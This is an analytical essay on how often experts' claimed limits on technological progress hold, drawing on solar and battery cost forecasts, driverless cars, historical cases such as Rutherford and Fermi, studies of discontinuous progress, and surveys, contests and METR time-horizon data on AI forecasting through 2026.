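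Overconfidence is better documented among the experts. Meng and colleagues found that the ranges experts gave for costs in 2030 were generally narrower than those from the models. Farmer and Lafond made a similar observation about individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity. In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini found that specialists in private companies were more confident than academics and public officials. Narrow ranges explain why so many outcomes fell outside them, but not why most of the outcomes were costs lower than forecast.

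Concern for reputation could explain why the experts' errors were on the cautious side. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher at Imperial College London, told Quartz that experts who predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years risk being "laughed out of the room". The cost of solar systems did fall by about 80% in the 2010s. Experts risk less by being too cautious than by being too bold, because many of their peers will have made the same mistake. This is one researcher's impression, not a measurement. Farmer and Lafond also name herding, shared information and vested interests as sources of bias in expert forecasts.

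Experts also had sensible reasons to distrust the trend. Gambhir and colleagues list many objections to experience curves, including the lack of a firm theory behind them and the use of prices instead of costs, which companies rarely reveal. A shortage of materials can also stop prices from falling, as in early 2021, when expensive silicon pushed solar prices up.

A forecaster who wanted to extend the trend would also have had to choose among widely differing estimates of it. In 13 studies that Gambhir and colleagues tabulate, the estimated fall in solar costs per doubling ranged from 10% to 47%, depending on the data and the period. After five doublings, costs would be 59% of their starting level at the first rate and 4% at the second. For onshore wind, the estimates ranged from a fall of 32% per doubling to a rise of 11%.

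### Short records and broken trends

The random-walk method uses only the first and last costs in the record to estimate the drift, so one bad figure at either end changes the whole forecast. Prices also understate progress when quality improves, as it did for televisions between 1970 and 2010. These problems are worst for new technologies, which are often the ones people most want to forecast. For electrolysers, *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that several reasonable versions of the experience curve give very different forecasts even when they assume the same fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. For example, they make different assumptions about whether production in one country lowers costs in another.

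DNA sequencing shows how far off a forecast can be when the trend breaks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover 13 years, the cost of sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year (a drift of −0.84). Extending that trend from January 2015, when sequencing a genome cost $3,970, gives about $8 for May 2022. The actual cost was still more than $500. The error formula allows for misses of this size, because the volatility was 0.83 and a typical error after seven years would have been a factor of 17. But a forecast that uncertain is of little use. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster generally have larger shocks, so extending a short, steep trend is risky, in AI or elsewhere.

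Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has fallen faster with each doubling since about 2010 than it did before. A forecaster in 2009 could not have found this acceleration in the earlier data. The paper projects that the cost will drop from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040 if the faster rate continues and the mass launched each year keeps growing by 13.3%.

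Forecasters also have to decide when exponential growth in production will end. The electric truck paper reports that battery packs get 28% cheaper with each doubling of production and that production grows by 60% a year. If both trends continued from 2024 to 2050, yearly production would grow about 200,000-fold and a kilowatt-hour of storage would cost around 35 cents. The paper's forecast is $27, which corresponds to only four or five doublings, so it must assume much slower growth. Most of the difference therefore comes from a judgement about future demand, not from the experience curve.

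Where the record is too short, experts may do better rating a technology's features than forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much engineers must adapt it to each site. Researchers then use data from older technologies of the same type to convert these ratings into a likely fall in cost per doubling. When the method's developers checked it against solar panels, onshore wind and solar plants that use mirrors, the predicted ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. They already knew those costs when they made the comparisons, so the method has yet to pass a test on a new technology.

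## How often do claimed speed limits hold?

Well-known failures show that claimed speed limits can be wrong, but not how often, because limits that fail are more likely to be remembered than ones that hold. If an expert says that something cannot change faster than a given rate, and it doesn't, there is little reason to write about it. Okun's estimate of the output lost to disinflation, the floor costs for solar panels, the old belief that climate changes only slowly and Haldane's 300 generations are all well known partly because later evidence went against them.

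### The arithmetic of selection bias

Suppose experts state 100 limits and 20 of them fail. If later writers remember half of the 20 failures but only a tenth of the 80 limits that held, they will remember 10 failures and 8 limits that held. Failures will make up 56% of the cases they remember, although the true share is 20%.

This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases someone has collected differ systematically from all the cases there were. If *f* is the true share of limits that fail, and a failure is *s* times as likely to be remembered as a success, the share of failures among remembered cases is

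*r* = *sf* / (*sf* + 1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives the true share:

*f* = *r* / (*r* + *s*(1 − *r*))

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on *s*, which is how many times more likely a failed limit is to be remembered than one that held. Nobody has measured *s*. If 90% of the remembered cases are failures, the true share is 64% when *s* is 5, 31% when it is 20 and 8% when it is 100. If a list contains only failures, the formula gives 100% for any *s*, because the collector left out the limits that held, which are needed for the correction.

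The failure rate also depends on how we count. The ten solar floor costs that the average price had fallen below by 2020 could count as ten failures or one, since all ten were about the same technology.

A list of predictions made before the outcome was known doesn't depend on what people remember. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had experts score the list in 2002, and they judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. The list doesn't test speed limits directly, because Kahn and Wiener were predicting what would happen, but it shows that forecasters often expect change too soon. City Journal gives other examples from a 1974 book by the editors of *U.S. News & World Report*, who expected hands-free driving at 100 miles an hour and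 the end of the internal-combustion engine before 2000.

### Technologies that stayed expensive

Most technologies never get permanently cheaper. Way and colleagues give the example of carbon capture, which oil companies have used commercially for 50 years to push more oil out of the ground, and which is no cheaper now despite much effort. Nuclear power has become more expensive. Only a few technologies improve steadily, at rates of up to 40–50% a year for transistors and optical fibres. A claim that the cost of a randomly chosen technology could not fall by more than 5% a year would usually have been right.

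New drugs have become far more expensive to develop. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, so the cost per drug rose by about 8% a year. During the last decade of that period, DNA sequencing became thousands of times cheaper, and drug companies hoped it would help them find better drugs. But most of the money goes on drugs that fail and on trials in people, and sequencing did little to shorten the trials. The decline in approvals per dollar seems to have stopped around 2010.

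Fusion has disappointed optimists the longest. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. It took until December 2022 for an experiment, at the National Ignition Facility in California, to get more energy from fusion than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. It released about 3 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

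One claimed speed limit, for fusion power, depended on funding. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency compared five budgets. It predicted that the largest would produce a demonstration plant by about 1990 and that the smallest would never produce one. Actual spending later fell below even the smallest budget. The prediction that so little money would never produce a plant has held, but we can't tell whether the agency was right about the faster programmes, because nobody funded them.

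### Driverless cars

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people could use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021, and John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides by the same year. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

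Google's project, which became Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin spoke. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). But California had just barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction, and the company had paused freeway rides nationwide.

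Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Americans, who drive over three trillion miles a year, cover that distance in about 45 minutes. The forecasts for 2020 and 2021 were therefore much too optimistic about scale, but less wrong about when the technology would work at all.

The delay is partly due to how hard it is to prove that a car is safe. If deaths occur at a rate *λ* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*λm*), which drops to 5% when *m* is about 3/*λ*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier. The largest driverless fleet in the United States took about ten years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common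 than deaths, so differences in injury rates can be detected sooner. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Sceptics have been wrong too. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks had allowed at least fourteen years, about 2.2 times the six and a half it took. Waymo's staff still advise the cars remotely when they get stuck, so a strict reader might not count them as fully driverless. Driverless cars can therefore be an example of slow change or of a broken speed limit, depending on which forecast we choose.

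### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

Writers on AI risk often use early flight and nuclear energy to show that experts can miss a technology that is about to arrive. Toby Ord does so in *The Precipice* (2020), as does Eliezer Yudkowsky in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Stuart Russell also uses one of the nuclear cases. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* examines these stories and finds them less clear than the retellings suggest.

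In 1908, Wilbur Wright told a French flying club that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. The only evidence for the remark is their later accounts, which differ. In another account, quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur said he had predicted that flight would come but would "not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered "a thousand years", and Time has printed that version as fact. The brothers were discouraged in 1901 because their new glider produced too little lift, although the engineer Octave Chanute told them that nobody had ever done better. Aird suggests that Wilbur may have been venting his frustration or may have embellished the story later.

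It is also unclear how many experts thought flight was impossible. The FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* claims that scientists and the public were nearly certain of it, but its example is an 1897 line from the *Washington Post*. Aird checked two quotations from a popular list of such statements and could trace only one.

Hardly anyone repeats Wright's other forecast, though it was closer to a real speed limit. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he wrote that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He probably overestimated the time needed, since Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris in January 1908, about four years after the Wrights' first flight. But three rivals, Archdeacon, Santos and Ferber, had predicted that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months, and two years later nobody had.

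In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for power in "the transformation of the atoms was talking moonshine", according to a report in *The Times* quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. A few collisions released a lot of energy, but most protons missed, so on average the method used far more energy than it produced. He was right about that, and the method is still not a practical way to generate power. The remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who soon thought of using neutrons in a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others.

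Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the possibility. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared the release of nuclear energy before the world had learned to live in peace. Ord replies that even if Rutherford was hiding his view, the public could not rely on what a leading expert said. Aird accepts this only for subjects where experts have a motive to hide what they think.

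In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent. In December 1942 he ran the first nuclear reactor. His forecast may still have been sound, since about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. A 10% forecast is five times as likely to come true if such forecasts come true half the time as if they come true a tenth of the time, so this one would be moderate evidence against Fermi if it had been picked at random, which it was not. There was also no consensus that a chain reaction was unlikely, because Szilard took the danger seriously.

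Several readers disagreed with Aird in replies to his post. One argued that Fermi's estimate of 10% still shows how little he knew four years before the reactor, and that an expert who says "remote" when he means 10% misleads the public as badly as one who is wrong. Another thought the flaws in these examples were no worse than those in most twentieth-century expert predictions.

Aird mainly objects to how writers found these cases. People who search for embarrassing forecasts will find a few whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1%, so finding them is almost no evidence of how often experts are right. Evans makes a similar point in *Not even wrong* about inventions that people dismissed as toys. These included aircraft and mobile phones, but also many inventions that never became anything more than toys.

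The stories can still give a minimum for how often important technologies surprise people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Aird that if there are 100 really important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies do so. Ord also needs only a few cases to support his conclusion that the doubts of eminent scientists are a reason for scepticism, but not a reason "to bet our lives" that a technology won't arrive.

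### A search for sudden jumps

Kokotajlo also suggested a better sample than these anecdotes, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, a public offer of rewards, and image searches for abrupt graphs. It found usable data for 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the intensity of artificial light and the strength of chess programs.

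They measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. If a record that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

Ten events passed both tests. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), Katja Grace describes all ten:

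| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic |
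| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Some famous inventions, including penicillin and Eli Whitney's cotton gin, produced no clear jump in the measures the researchers checked. Chess programs improved very smoothly.

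The size of a jump can depend on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but Grace notes that warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that one.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar trends, because its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the sample is heavily skewed towards trends with jumps. Even in this sample, a trend had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a jump in a given year. Kokotajlo considers the sample less biased than the anecdotes because the researchers chose trends that looked abrupt, whether or not experts had been surprised.

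Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the skew in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were not thinking about jumps. After some quick reading, he judged that 12 of them had shown a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. If 8% and 32% are both right, the selection formula gives an *s* of about 5.4, meaning AI Impacts' search was about five times as likely to pick up a trend with a jump as a trend without one. The comparison is rough because Sempere counted whole technologies and AI Impacts counted single measures. One of AI Impacts' researchers thought 8% might still be too high for a narrow technology, since some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies.

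Neither study measures how often experts' limits fail. Solar costs fell below one predicted floor after another without any sudden jump, and some jumps need not have surprised anyone. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, so anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump of 1957, as Grace points out. Nobody seems to have collected a fair sample of stated limits and checked how many held. The closest substitute is the comparison of experts' cost ranges with actual costs, which covered only six technologies.

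### What separates the limits that held from those that broke

Any pattern is tentative because the cases are few and none was chosen at random. The best supported is that claimed limits tend to fail when they contradict a long trend. Solar power had been getting cheaper for decades at a much faster rate than modellers projected, and the United States had already lowered inflation with much less lost output than Okun estimated. Carbon capture, nuclear power and drug development had no record of falling costs, and people who expected little improvement were right. Way and colleagues find that rates of improvement are remarkably consistent among technologies that do improve. But Grace counted a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

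Limits also fail when experts apply what they know about one method to every method. Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with protons was not a practical source of power, but neutrons made one possible. Sanger sequencing could never have produced a $1,000 genome, but newer methods did. Even a limit based on physics can fail this way. Physicists thought the standard theory of superconductors, published in 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 a ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin, though few had expected that kind of material to superconduct at all.

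A limit on a single measure seems to break more easily than a limit on overall usefulness. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. An engineer can often improve one measure by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, but they were small and could not be aimed at anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they were cheaper per unit of explosive power. Driverless cars and new drugs have to do many things well at once, and their makers have to prove that accidents and side effects are rare. The number of parts in a technology is a less certain explanation for the difference, because the measures closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

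A speed limit that assumes ordinary effort can fail when spending is unusually high. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build the first nuclear weapons, and governments paid for Covid-19 vaccine factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The evidence for this feature is the weakest, because large budgets have also produced little. Ford and its partners spent billions on driverless cars before giving up, and half a century of work on carbon capture has not lowered its cost.

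## Have forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress?

Most of the cases so far became famous because somebody turned out to be wrong. The record on AI is less distorted, because since 2016 several groups have asked researchers and forecasters long lists of questions and kept the answers, right or wrong. These researchers and forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at language and mathematics. Company leaders and people who predicted big changes to jobs often expected too much too soon.

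### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers to estimate the year by which AI was as likely as not to reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the median answers and judged them "just right" overall. He counted six milestones that came sooner than expected and six that came later, and the date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI progressed faster than expected in language and programming but slower in games and robotics.

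Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with about 740 researchers and the same wording. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all before the median forecast date. Any milestone reached by then had to be early, since the earliest median date was 2024. A better sign of error is that AI reached eight of the nine before the researchers gave it even a 10% chance of doing so. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, this should have happened with at most about three of the 32. These errors were not independent, because ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones by itself. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

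The researchers surveyed in 2022 also gave a date for the history essay two years later than their predecessors had, and they expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, a few for easy tasks and about fifty for hard ones, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later. If he is right, the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck.

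The answers about human-level AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 the median date was 2061 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. A third survey in 2023, with about four times as many researchers as the second, gave 2047 and 2116, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than those in the 2022 survey, but still 69 years apart. Such different answers to nearly the same question suggest that the researchers did not have firm views about the speed of AI.

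Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus changed their minds more often. Alexander reports that their predicted arrival date for a fairly modest kind of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared, then moved about 15 years later, and then became much earlier in 2022 after Google published results that largely confirmed an existing trend.

### Contests on benchmarks

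A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, so forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest to predict the best AI scores on two benchmarks in June 2022. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MATH contains problems from American high-school competitions. The forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13% and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs.

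The MATH score therefore rose by 43 percentage points instead of 6, about 7 times the forecast rise. Percentage points exaggerate the error, because a score that follows an S-curve rises slowly at first even when the model improves steadily. Log-odds (the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) turn such a curve into a straight line, and on that scale the rise was 3.8 times the forecast. Extending the past trend might not have produced a better forecast. The creators of MATH had found that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms.

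Steinhardt did much better a year later, when he forecast both scores for July 2023. Progress was slightly slower than his median forecast on MATH (41st percentile) and slightly faster on MMLU (66th percentile).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened in AI:

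| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models caused all four of these errors, so the errors are related. The superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the actual amount. Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of those questions were about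 rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well.

### People who expected fast progress

Forecasters who already expected AI to advance quickly did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey from an AI newsletter or on X, forecast results for the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

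| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office work on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

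The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Actual revenue was nearly double their forecast. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only about $19 billion.

A standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, set up by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, did worse on one of the same benchmarks, FrontierMath. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls that in August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, and that most of the panel expected less. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. The newsletter's readers had made a nearly perfect forecast for 2025 with older data, so a lack of information does not fully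 explain the panel's error.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he forecast a pace between the new trend and the old one. He also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The panel was also too cautious about programming. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of fifteen, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them. But Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, so the small number of problems does not fully explain the error.

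### The largest errors were in mathematics

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, was meant to resist AI for years. The best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). That same month, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November and was also found with AI.

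AI researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal much later than it did. Their median date was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in 2022, but AI reached that level by the autumn of 2026 at the latest. The wait they forecast was therefore at least 5 times the actual wait in 2016, and about 3.5 times in 2022. The verdict that the 2016 forecasts were "just right" dates from 2023, before AI had reached this milestone.

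The error was larger in a December 2024 survey. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. They expected it to take about 29 years and it took less than two, so they were off by a factor of roughly 17, compared with 5.8 for forecasts of solar costs.

Other experts were much less sceptical. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher and another quarter at around 30% or lower. A 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with success in 2026, but it doesn't suggest that the median expert expected it so soon. Todd had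 given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

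*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *β* is how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, and is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, not the model's, which is usually much shorter.

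METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. It noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but had only six data points for this. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that an update in early 2026 confirmed the faster trend, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

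Anyone extending the trend therefore had to choose which one to extend. A forecaster describes making this choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in early 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to 24 in case the faster trend was real, and a month later thought 24 was too low. By November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the long-run trend was too low by a factor of two, and a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth in a year, would have been about right.

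The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the same mistake. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

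The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to account for this and other sources of uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it added much longer tasks for the November update.

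Making a task ten times longer does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those which take two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. A model that improved at a constant rate would make the first step quickly and then seem to slow down.

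### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Among the failures, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

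The editors choose the loudest predictions, which are often the boldest, so one success in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. A prediction that comes true late can also be less wrong than it looks. Todd finds that developments AI company leaders expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Hinton's prediction and the promises of driverless cars for 2020 were wrong by much more. Todd adds that most forecasters, including himself, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

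The most detailed forecast of fast progress is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over the work of programmers and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so twelve months of predicted progress took about eighteen months. They raised the figure to 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August, when they published the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* with a colleague.

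The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario's largest AI company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was at 104% of the pace in one version of the authors' model, but 66% of the pace in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. The average also depends on how the predictions are combined. If Lifland and Kokotajlo had counted each prediction separately instead of grouping them by category, the February figure would have been 75% using the mean or 84% using the median.

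The authors were assessing their own work, though they published their calculations. They had also presented the scenario as the single most likely course of events, and several of them thought slower progress was more likely than not. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of so large a speed-up by then was less than 4%.

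Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the forecast's technical predictions, such as chatbots writing notes to themselves before answering, held up well, but that most of its predictions about politics and culture did not.

### Benchmark scores and real work

A forecaster can be badly wrong about a benchmark but roughly right about how useful AI is. Benchmark problems usually come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. METR also compares models with people who are new to a project and lack an experienced employee's background knowledge.

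*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train models by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. This is harder when success takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research project.

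Few forecasters have made dated predictions about how well AI does a whole job, so nobody can say whether they underestimated that as well. There is more evidence on how much AI is used. Todd reports that most forecasters on the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Both forecasts were underestimates, like those on benchmarks, but the errors were much smaller than the ones in mathematics. Revenue also shows only what customers will pay for, which may be a tool that makes programmers faster rather than one that replaces them.

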